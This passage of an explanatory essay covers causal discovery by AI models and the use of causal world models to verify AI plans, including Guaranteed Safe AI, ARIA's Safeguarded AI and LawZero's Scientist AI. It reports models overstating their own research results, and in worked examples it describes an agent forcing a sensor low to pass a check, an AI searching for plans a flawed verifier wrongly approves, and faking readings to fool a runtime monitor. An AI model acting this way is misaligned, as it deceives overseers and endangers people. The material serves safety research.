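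Models in this test often stopped too early. They left about half of their experiments unused, and failed runs ended with explanations that contradicted the model's own data. Telling the model to check its explanation against the data raised success from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables.

### Games and research as evidence of causal discovery

Two better-known tests also involve learning by acting. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was reporting scores of 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

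This is strong evidence that models can now learn what their own actions do in an unfamiliar setting, which nobody could have written down for them. But it covers only the easier part of causal discovery. The player chooses every action and sees the result immediately, so hidden common causes hardly matter. Winning a game also doesn't require knowing how things on the screen affect one another, just as the agent in the sealed chamber could reach its goals even if it had the barometer's causal direction backwards.

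Epoch AI, a research group, set a much harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave models thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments and asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

Experiments on training are causal experiments, since the researcher changes one part of the process and measures the effect. But a model could judge every experiment correctly and still fail because it never came up with a good method, so the low scores are better evidence about invention than about causal inference. The models' reports are more relevant here because the models overstated the results in them, much as models in CausalDS gave intervals that were too narrow. Two newer models did better, but they already had information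 about the human method, so their results don't measure discovery.

### How people compare

People also find unfamiliar and abstract problems harder. The best-known evidence is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most succeed when the rule is about the legal drinking age, but few do when a rule with the same logical form is about letters and numbers. A drop in accuracy when names are changed therefore doesn't prove that a model or a person can't reason. Yu and Zhou didn't test their placeholder questions on people, so nobody knows how much of Caliper's drop is specific to language models.

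*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* compares how well adults and language models discover causes. Both tested four objects on an imaginary machine to find out which ones turned it on. Either of two objects was enough under an "or" rule, while both were needed under an "and" rule, which people expect less. The table shows how often each group found both the objects and the rule.

| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
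|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The less expected rule was harder for everyone, and GPT-5 did better on it than the average adult. The study emphasises that most models fell short of the best human participants, but those participants were chosen because they had got everything right. When they succeeded on the "and" rule, GPT-5 needed roughly 10 tests and the adults roughly 11.

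The advantage of choosing one's own tests depended on seeing their results. Under the "and" rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of tests someone else had chosen, and only 12% of them identified the right objects.

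## Does causal structure make a model shorter and learning faster?

Even on a machine with four objects, GPT-5 needed about ten tests to find the causes. Supporters of causal structure expect such effort to be worthwhile, because a causal model should take less space and need less new data when conditions change.

### Short graphs that are not causal

A graph can need far fewer numbers than a full table. For ten yes-or-no variables, the table needs 1,023 numbers, while a graph with at most two direct causes per variable needs no more than 35 (1 + 2 + 8 × 4).

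Any graph with few arrows gives a saving like this, whether or not the arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a disease causes nine symptoms, each independently of the others. The causal graph needs one number for how common the disease is and two for each symptom, 19 in all. Reversing one arrow gives a graph in which fever causes the disease and the disease causes the other eight symptoms. This graph also needs 19 numbers and fits the records equally well, but it wrongly implies that bringing down the fever would prevent the disease.

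If all nine arrows are reversed, the graph also needs arrows among the symptoms, which are correlated because they share a cause, and it generally requires all 1,023 numbers. A badly wrong order can therefore make a model far longer. However, several graphs may tie for the shortest, and only one of them correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

Pearl considers a different kind of size, the number of possible causal questions, and argues that there are too many for anyone to memorise the answers. With ten yes-or-no variables, one can ask for the probability of any one variable while each of the other nine is unmentioned, observed to be 0 or 1, or set to 0 or 1. That makes 10 × 5^9, or about 20 million, questions. With 30 variables there are more than 10^21, even without counterfactuals.

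A causal graph with 35 numbers is enough to calculate all 20 million answers. A non-causal graph of the same size also gives an answer to every question, but many of its answers about interventions are wrong. So a causal model compresses the results of experiments as well as the observations, which sparsity alone doesn't achieve. This argument rules out only a list of stored answers, and a neural network might calculate the answers in some other way.

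### The algorithmic Markov condition

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a reason to expect the causal direction to have the shorter description. The paper measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print the string s and then stop. A million zeros have a low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. Choosing a different computer changes K by at most a constant, so statements about K hold only up to a constant.

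Two strings share information if one program can print both in fewer bits than two separate programs need. Janzing and Schölkopf propose that when two objects share a lot of information, one influenced the other or something influenced both. For example, two similar texts may have a common source. A long match alone doesn't show a causal link, because a short program may be able to print the matching part. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, they seem to have colluded, but a short program can print those digits if they are the digits of π.

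The algorithmic Markov condition applies this idea to a causal graph. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the objects that it does not affect provide no further information about it. The shortest description of everything then consists of a description of how each object arises from its direct causes:

K(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_j K(x_j | pa_j*), up to a constant

where pa_j* is the shortest description of the direct causes of x_j.

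Janzing and Schölkopf extend the condition from objects to mechanisms. Imagine a source that produces values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. If a description of the source made the machine easier to describe, there would have to be some link between their designs, such as an engineer who built both. Without a link, the shortest description of how X and Y vary together is a description of the source, P(X), followed by one of the machine, P(Y | X). The reverse pair, P(Y) and P(X | Y), also determines how they vary together, so it can't be shorter than the shortest description. Therefore, if X causes Y,

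K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)), up to a constant.

The main example is a two-valued cause that shifts a bell curve. To illustrate with invented figures, a heater is on half the time, and the room averages 22°C when it is on and 16°C when it is off, with a spread of 1°C around each average. Describing this from cause to effect takes a fair coin for the heater's state and three numbers for the temperature: the midpoint of 19°C, the shift of 3°C to either side, and the spread of 1°C.

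The description from effect to cause starts with a two-humped distribution of temperatures, which takes the same three numbers, and then adds a curve for the chance that the heater is on at each temperature. This curve repeats information already given, because it crosses 50% at 19°C and its steepness depends on the shift divided by the square of the spread. If the temperature came first, the curve would cross 50% exactly midway between the humps only by an unlikely coincidence.

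Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reverse description, P(Y) and P(X | Y), is at most twice as long as the causal one, up to a constant, because the joint distribution of X and Y determines both of its parts. Suppose there are eight possibilities for P(X) and eight for P(Y | X). Specifying each takes 3 bits, or 6 in total. If each of the 64 combinations gives a different P(Y) and a different P(X | Y), specifying each of those takes 6 bits, or 12 in total. A factor of two is small compared with the reduction from 1,023 numbers to 35, which comes from sparsity.

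### Why the condition is a postulate

*Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) states the inequality as a theorem, but the theorem assumes that P(X) and P(Y | X) share no information. This assumption cannot be proved mathematically, because it is a claim about how causes and mechanisms arise in the world.

The premise that describing a cause doesn't help describe its mechanism can fail. If a clinic chooses its drugs to suit its patients, a description of the patients helps to describe what the drugs do. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of a process in a steady state. The rule for moving forward in time also fixes the long-run distribution, and together these determine the rule for moving backward. The backward rule is therefore at most a constant longer than the forward one, and comparing their lengths doesn't reveal the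 direction of time.

Even where the premise holds, no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the first string whose K exceeds a million bits. But that string would then have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its K being over a million. Any compression program gives an upper limit on K, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter description exists.

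Applying K to probabilities causes further problems. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/π has a short description, but a coin whose probability is a long random decimal does not, even if the two are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats the objection that nobody can determine a distribution completely from data, which makes it hard to give the postulate empirical content.

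### What practical code lengths can show

Researchers therefore replace K with a code length they can calculate. They choose a family of models, such as smooth curves with bell-shaped noise, calculate the total description length of the model and data in each direction, and call the direction with the shorter total causal.

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, prove a link between this procedure and the inequality. With ideal codes for the true distribution, the expected total length is

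K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y), the entropy, is the average number of bits needed for the data once the distribution is known. The entropy is the same in both directions, so any difference must come from the length of the model. This is why the clinic's records took the same number of bits under two opposite graphs.

The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular sample may give the wrong answer. It also assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause, and a practical code approaches the ideal only if its family of models includes the true one. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) argue in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* that very flexible models can fit the data equally well in either direction, so the choice depends on which distributions the researcher assumed to be likely in advance. They accept some probability of error in return for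 this flexibility. They also point out that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, because it depends on how the model is written.

Code-length methods have some success on real data. The usual test is the Tübingen benchmark, which has about 100 pairs of real variables whose causal direction is known. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, tested four methods on it. They measured how well each method could identify the causal direction using only its estimate of the difference in code length between the two candidate causes. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect score is 100.

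| | SLOPE | COMIC | bQCD | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.5 | 76.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| Length of the cause alone | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

In theory, the description length of the cause should also be informative, since a description of the effect includes some information about the mechanism. Brogueira and Figueiredo blame crude codes for the gap between theory and practice. SLOPE, for instance, encodes the cause as if all its values were equally likely. These methods mostly compare how well a curve fits in each direction, so their success is only weak evidence for the postulate. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports that description lengths also tend to show traces of causal direction in language data, where researchers know, for example, whether people produced a text or its label first.

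### When one mechanism changes

The case for causal structure is stronger when conditions change. Suppose X makes Y more likely, and only the frequency of X changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal description** | | |
| P(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(Y = 1) when X = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Reverse description** | | |
| P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| P(X = 1) when Y = 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
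| P(X = 1) when Y = 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Before the change, each description contains three numbers, so neither is shorter. Afterwards, as with the weather stations, the causal description needs one new number and the reverse description needs three. If a learner re-estimates these numbers by counting, its average prediction error is roughly proportional to how many it estimates, divided by the number of examples. A learner using the reverse description therefore needs about three times as many examples for the same accuracy.

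It needs them only because of how it stores its knowledge. Anyone who has the reverse description and knows that only P(X) has changed can use Bayes' rule to work out the causal description, re-estimate one number and convert back.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested the idea on pairs of variables with ten possible values each. If only the cause's distribution changes, the causal model has 9 numbers to relearn and the reverse model has 99. They trained both models on plenty of data, changed the distribution of the cause, and then updated both by gradient descent, one example at a time. They did this 10,000 times, with 100 initial distributions and 100 changes to each.

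The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models became equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage if the mechanism changed instead of the cause, since the causal model would then have to relearn up to 90 numbers. They also proposed using adaptation speed to identify which variable is the cause. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) objects that measuring adaptation speed takes a lot of time, and instead compares how well the models generalise to the new data.

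### When the reverse model adapts faster

Counting parameters is not a rigorous argument for models that learn by gradient descent, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out. The usual limits on its error don't depend on how many numbers have to change. After T examples, the expected error is at most

(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where B limits the size of each gradient, c sets the step size, and δ is the squared distance between the old parameters and the new ones. With the best choice of c, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to δ.

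A network usually stores a probability p as something like its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The table below gives the distances on that scale. Its first row covers the change in the cause described above. In the second row, someone sets the effect, Y, to 1 in 90% of cases, whatever X is, and P(X = 1) stays at 0.5.

| | Causal: numbers changed | Causal: squared distance | Reverse: numbers changed | Reverse: squared distance |
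|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause changes | 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 10.7 |
| Effect set from outside | 2 | 13.5 | 3 | 8.7 |

When someone sets the effect, the causal model has fewer numbers to change, but the overall change is larger, mainly because P(Y = 1) when X = 0 must rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In this case, the bound is better for the reverse model.

Le Priol and colleagues proved that if the cause changes and each variable has k possible values, the squared distance for the reverse model is at least k times that for the causal model. If someone sets the effect, either model may be closer, depending on the old and new distributions. In one set of simulations, using variables with 20 values, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model was still faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common.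 In another set, also with 20 values but designed so that observations did not reveal the causal direction, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

So the causal model is not always the fastest to adapt, even when an intervention affects only one mechanism. This result also weakens the proposal to infer causal direction from adaptation speed, unless the learner knows which variable changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, to the analysis and finds that the causal and reverse models adapt equally fast when only that attribute's distribution changes.

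### Larger graphs

The more variables a causal model has, the more mechanisms it may be able to keep. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared models of simulated systems with 10 and 20 variables. Each model used one small network per variable. In the causal version, each network took only that variable's direct causes as input, while in the unstructured version it took every other variable. The researchers then intervened on one variable in a way the models had not encountered and had the models predict the value of each variable from the rest.

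The causal models did better when data were scarce, both before and after adapting, and the advantage was greater in graphs with few arrows. Other models can fail badly in such graphs because they rely on effects to predict causes. If a model predicts rain from wet streets, its predictions will be wrong when someone hoses the street. A network restricted to causes avoids this error, but it also ignores useful evidence when nothing has changed, such as wet streets that nobody has hosed.

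These savings were measured under favourable conditions. Scherrer and colleagues provided the causal variables, allowed no hidden common causes and gave one version the true graph. Another version learned the graph using data from interventions, and any fair measure of its efficiency must include those data.

### A claim about training time

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, proposes training two networks from scratch, one to predict Y from X and the other to predict X from Y, and treating the direction that reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps as causal. Both networks use the same data, so learning in the causal direction would save computation but not samples.

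Tamim argues that a network predicting an effect Y from its cause X always learns faster on average than one predicting X from Y if Y is a nonlinear function of X plus independent noise, different values of X give different values of the function, and both variables are rescaled to the same variance. Intuitively, the first network's errors shrink towards pure noise, while the second network's errors remain tied to its input. In simulations with six network designs, treating the faster direction as the causal one was right in all 30 trials for a sine function and all 30 for an exponential. For a cubic function, it was right in 26 of 30 trials with rescaling and 6 of 30 without. It failed on linear relationships with Gaussian noise, where in theory no method can find the direction.

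However, the general claim is false. Suppose X lies in two narrow clusters, each one unit wide and centred on −10 and 10. The mechanism moves the centres to −1 and 1, keeps the widths the same, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. After rescaling, noise makes up about 5.5% of the variance of Y, so no forward network can reach Tamim's threshold of 5% error. But Y nearly always reveals which cluster X came from, and this accounts for about 99% of the variance of X, so the backward network can reach the threshold and the method would choose the wrong direction. Giving X a tiny probability of falling outside the clusters satisfies the theorem's remaining condition on X without changing the result. The error in the proof is the assumption that the best possible backward prediction is always worse than the best possible forward one.

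Tamim also reports 96% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, well above the older methods. But most pairs scored close to zero, meaning the two directions took almost equally long, so the result depends largely on very small differences in time.

### Savings for robots and other agents

There is much less evidence for complicated environments. Aether AI says its causal approach lets AI learn from far less data, but The Next Web's article reporting this gives no figures.

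The saving reported for CausalWM, the robot video model that Huang helped to develop, is in computation, not data. To test whether the model also saves data, researchers could train it with and without its flow and pointmaps on, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 hours of video and compare how much video each version needs to reach the same score.

In reinforcement learning, causal structure can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn a model. Suppose 30 yes-or-no variables describe a robot's surroundings, which makes about a billion states. To try an action 100 times in every state, the robot would need about 100 billion steps. If each variable's next value depends on only three current values, the robot has just eight combinations to learn about for each variable, and every step provides an example for all 30 variables. If the combinations are equally common, 800 steps per action provide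 about 100 examples of each. The robot also knows that the causal arrows run from current values to next values, because causes come before effects, but it still has to find out which three current values affect each variable.

This comparison overstates the benefit of causal structure, because hardly anyone would train a robot to treat a billion states as unrelated. An ordinary neural network also applies what it learns in one state to similar ones. Tamim's own theory has the same limitation. Its bound on the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of arrows, and Tamim claims an exponential saving over learners that represent every combination separately. But Tamim states that this advantage does not extend to parametric learners that also divide the problem along the graph's arrows, and that no experiment has yet confirmed the advantage.

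### The price of the graph and the appeal of shortcuts

Any saving must be weighed against the effort of finding the causal graph. Suppose that discovering the causal direction takes 5,000 examples, and that adapting to each later change takes 100 examples with the causal model and 300 with the reverse model. The causal model then saves 200 examples per change, so it takes 25 changes to make up for the examples used in discovery. If an expert supplies the right graph, the saving starts with the first change. If conditions never change, there is no saving unless the system also needs to predict the effects of interventions.

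Choosing the shortest description can even lead a learner to the wrong cause. Suppose a classifier for cows could use either of two rules. A rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits to state and is always right, while a rule based on a grassy background takes 10 bits and is right 95% of the time. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per image, so it gives the shorter total description for up to about 3,500 images, or up to about 87,000 if it is right 99.9% of the time. Until it has seen more images than that, a learner that chooses the shortest description will rely on the background and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

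Hidden common causes can create similar shortcuts. In Tamim's example, family wealth raises both education and income, but a direct arrow from education to income gives a shorter description than one that includes wealth. Janzing and Schölkopf constructed an opposite case, where adding the hidden cause halves the length of the description. The shortest description therefore includes the hidden cause in some cases but omits it in others.

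More varied data makes the background rule less accurate. If the cows come from so many places that this rule is right only 70% of the time, the rule based on shape gives the shorter description after about 1,100 images, even for a learner with no causal structure built in.

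## Can an AI's plans be verified against a causal model of the world?

People may be able to use a causal model to check an AI's plans, even if the model doesn't reduce the amount of data the AI needs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a design that combines a mathematical world model of the AI system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

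The certificate can be made a condition for carrying out a plan. An AI proposes the plan, perhaps with a proof attached, and a small, simple program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a plan with a faulty proof is rejected. But a valid proof shows only that the plan is safe according to the world model. If that model predicts well but misrepresents cause and effect, even a perfect verifier can approve a dangerous plan.

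### Why the world model must be causal

In a hypothetical factory, a vessel is at high pressure 10% of the time. High pressure causes a rupture 20% of the time, and normal pressure never does. A sensor reports whether the pressure is high or low and is right 95% of the time. The specification allows a rupture risk of at most 0.5%. An AI agent proposes to force the sensor to read low. The figures for every 10,000 cases are as follows.

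| | Sensor left alone | Agent forces a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low readings | 8,600 | 10,000 |
| of which at high pressure | 50 | 1,000 |
| of which rupture | 10 | 200 |
| Rupture risk given a low reading | 0.12% | 2% |

A model that has learned only correlations gives the plan the risk that goes with a low reading, 0.12%, and the plan passes. A causal model removes the arrow from pressure to reading and gives a risk of 2%, so the plan is rejected. Both models predict the ordinary records perfectly, so testing them on more of those records would not reveal the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use.

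As with the barometer, a network trained on actions would arrive at the correct figure of 2% only if its data included agents forcing the sensor, whereas a model with the right causal graph needs no such examples.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes an alternative to an absolute limit, which is to limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose operators vent the vessel whenever the reading is high, and venting always prevents a rupture. If the agent does nothing, a rupture requires both high pressure and a wrong reading, so the risk is 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%. If the agent forces the reading low, the operators never vent and the risk is 2%, or 20 times as high. But if nobody acts on the readings, the risk is 2% either way, so a purely relative limit would let the agent tamper with the sensor.

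### Causal influence diagrams

A designer may want to rule out an agent's motive for tampering as well as the tampering itself. Causal influence diagrams add nodes to a causal graph for the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* analyses safety problems, including incentives and reward hacking, in causal terms.

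An agent's incentive to influence a variable can be defined exactly using the diagram. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but one variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the best decision's other effects stay the same. If the expected utility would change, the agent has an incentive to influence that variable. This can happen only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

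Suppose the agent scores 1 whenever the reading is low. It averages 0.86 if it leaves the sensor alone and 1 if it forces a low reading, so it has an incentive to tamper, through the chain decision → reading → utility. If it instead scores 1 whenever the vessel survives, and nobody acts on the reading, then the reading doesn't affect its utility and it has no reason to tamper. But if the operators vent on high readings, there is a new chain, decision → reading → venting → rupture → utility. The agent now gains by forcing the reading high, so that the operators always vent.

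This check uses only the arrows in the causal diagram. Without the chain, the incentive can't arise whatever the probabilities are, but finding the chain shows only that the incentive is possible. The check is limited because the designer has to know what the agent is trying to maximise, and training a network on a reward doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it.

### Is the model accurate enough?

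The argument for verifying plans in this way has four premises. The world model must be accurate to within known bounds, the specification must capture the harm, someone must be able to find and check the proof, and the deployed system must act as the verifier assumed. A plan gets no certificate if nobody can find a proof, but a dangerous plan may get a valid certificate if any of the other premises fails.

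Most critics dispute the first premise. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data on initial conditions.

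Defenders reply that the model can be incomplete as long as its errors have known limits. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so nobody has to prove a failure rate of zero. Suppose a plan to cool the vessel would cut the chance of high pressure to 2%. If the rupture rate is 20%, the risk is 0.4% and the plan passes. If engineers know only that the rupture rate is between 15% and 30%, a cautious verifier uses 30%, gets 0.6% and rejects the plan. A model like this, which covers everything the world might do, is called a sound over-approximation, and using one means rejecting some safe plans.

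Good bounds are harder to find for long plans because prediction errors can add up. If each step's predictions can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the predicted risk of a 100-step plan can be wrong by nearly 10 points. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn formal models as they act, and cites work in which researchers measured how far a learned model departed from its environment. But a measurement made in familiar conditions may not hold if a new plan takes the agent into unfamiliar ones.

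How accurate the model must be also depends on who chooses the plans. Omohundro, who favours formal proofs, argues that a weak model is often enough against a typical human adversary, but that a powerful AI will look for the model's weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 plans are too dangerous to carry out, and the model wrongly approves five of them. A plan picked at random from the 1,000 will almost certainly fail the check, but an AI that keeps searching until a plan passes will find one of the five. Omohundro proposes a stack of models like those in chip design, where a model of the circuit's physics justifies the simpler model above it.

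People are much harder to model than circuits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds by a co-author of the position paper, suggests that the approach could handle AI systems able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This is a serious difficulty because, to be safe, such a model might have to assume that any message could persuade anyone to do anything, and then no plan that involved talking to people would pass.

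Engineers can't build a world model by hand for every situation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write them. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. Of the 135 formal models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' reference versions. The average F1 score for structure was 0.37, and the main error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain.

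Some of these differences may be harmless, since the score can fall when a model splits one state into two. That may be why Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts and the older Llama 3.3 nine times. The researchers had also switched off the language models' reasoning. Still, a verifier could produce valid proofs about any of the 134 models, so a valid proof is not evidence that a model describes the right game.

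### Does the specification capture the harm?

A limit on ruptures doesn't restrict where the gas goes, so a plan that vents it into a crowded street would meet the specification, even if the world model correctly predicted that people would breathe it. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of harm is bound to be incomplete.

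Ammann accepts that once AI systems do most of the proving, trust depends mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme therefore plans tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and procedures that let the people affected decide which risks are acceptable. These should help with a vessel, where engineers can list most of what might go wrong, but they are less convincing for a general AI, because its plans may cause harms that nobody has anticipated.

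A reviewer can use a causal model to trace a plan's effects on variables that the specification leaves out. If the model includes the gas in the street, the reviewer can see that the plan changes it and add a limit. If both the model and the specification omit the gas, neither the reviewer nor the verifier will detect the omission.

### Can anyone find and check the proof?

Young also reports a proof that even simplified versions of a system's verification of its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims a more fundamental limit. It argues that any fixed, sound verifier has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify cases that comply with a policy.

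Some policies are easy to check, however complex the plan is. For example, a program can confirm that a plan never opens a particular valve by reading through the commands. For policies that are harder to check, a verifier that rejects some safe plans is still useful if the AI can find another plan that passes.

Proofs are usually much easier to check than to find, so designers can let an untrusted AI find a proof and then check it. Ammann's programme relies on this. One kind of certificate it lists gives each state a danger score and shows that the score never rises on average.

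Suppose a plan shuts the vessel down within an hour 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the pressure high. High pressure causes a rupture 20% of the time and otherwise returns to normal, after which the plan tries again. An AI proposes danger scores of 0 for shut down, 0.003 for normal pressure, 0.3 for high pressure and 1 for ruptured. The checker needs two sums:

- From normal pressure, the average next score is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which is no higher than 0.003.
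- From high pressure, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.003 = 0.2024, which is below 0.3.

Since the score never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most the starting score. Starting from normal pressure, the risk is therefore at most 0.3%, however many attempts the shutdown takes, and the exact figure is about 0.2%. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the scores. A real system has far too many states to check one by one, so Ammann proposes training neural networks to supply such scores and using other software to verify them.

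### Does the deployed system act as the verifier assumed?

Even with a good model and a valid proof, the system in the factory may differ from the one in the proof, for example because someone has updated the software or the valve has stuck. Yu traces how errors in observation, memory, execution or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. Ammann adds that a regulator who receives a proof needs some reason to believe that it applies to this particular system.

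Ammann proposes to keep checking during use. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller can take over. When the sensor works normally, 14% of readings are high. If readings are independent, the chance of 50 low ones in a row is about 0.05%, so the monitor would soon flag a sensor stuck on low. An agent that understood the monitor could defeat this check by faking a high reading 14% of the time.

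A proof guarantees safety only if the world model is right, and monitoring is a way to find out when it isn't. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but goes too far in arguing that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### Why Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

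In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably soon arrive without ARIA's help. Ammann, now the director, reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the mathematical toolkit.

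ARIA later shifted the main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, with both peaceful and harmful uses, might not become openly available. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. If attackers can use powerful AI without a gatekeeper, it becomes more urgent to strengthen the systems they might attack.

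ARIA did not say that verification had failed, but its new focus makes the first premise much easier to satisfy, because a program's code and the rules of its programming language supply most of the world model. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. One commenter calls much of the guaranteed-safety proposal vaporware but thinks the work on software security is worth saving.

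Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, clinical trials and scientific models. Ammann suggests that where the causal structure is uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which would be a much weaker guarantee. For example, both graphs of the clinic are consistent with its records, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether treatment helps.

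### LawZero's predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes replacing the single world model with Scientist AI, a system that weighs many possible world models. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's plan will cause harm, without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in this design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument.

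The first step is to label the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded as a claim someone made. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, though it is true that he wrote it. A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior that might favour short causal models with how well each model explains the data. Separate code decides whether to release each answer.

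The accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on causal modelling. The candidate explanations are structural causal models written as programs, and future events must follow mechanisms that also produced past ones, so that old data remain relevant. The Predictor also treats the release of its own answer as an intervention, because an answer can change what it predicts. Suppose the risk is 2% if operators do nothing and 0.1% if they vent the vessel, and they would vent it if told 2% but not if told 0.1%. Either answer would become false once the operators heard it, so the separate code has to choose the least inconsistent answer or withhold one.

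The guardrail also uses interventions, comparing the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. If a reassuring answer would stop operators from venting and raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. This guardrail relies on an estimate, unlike the verifier in Dalrymple's design, which relies on a proof.

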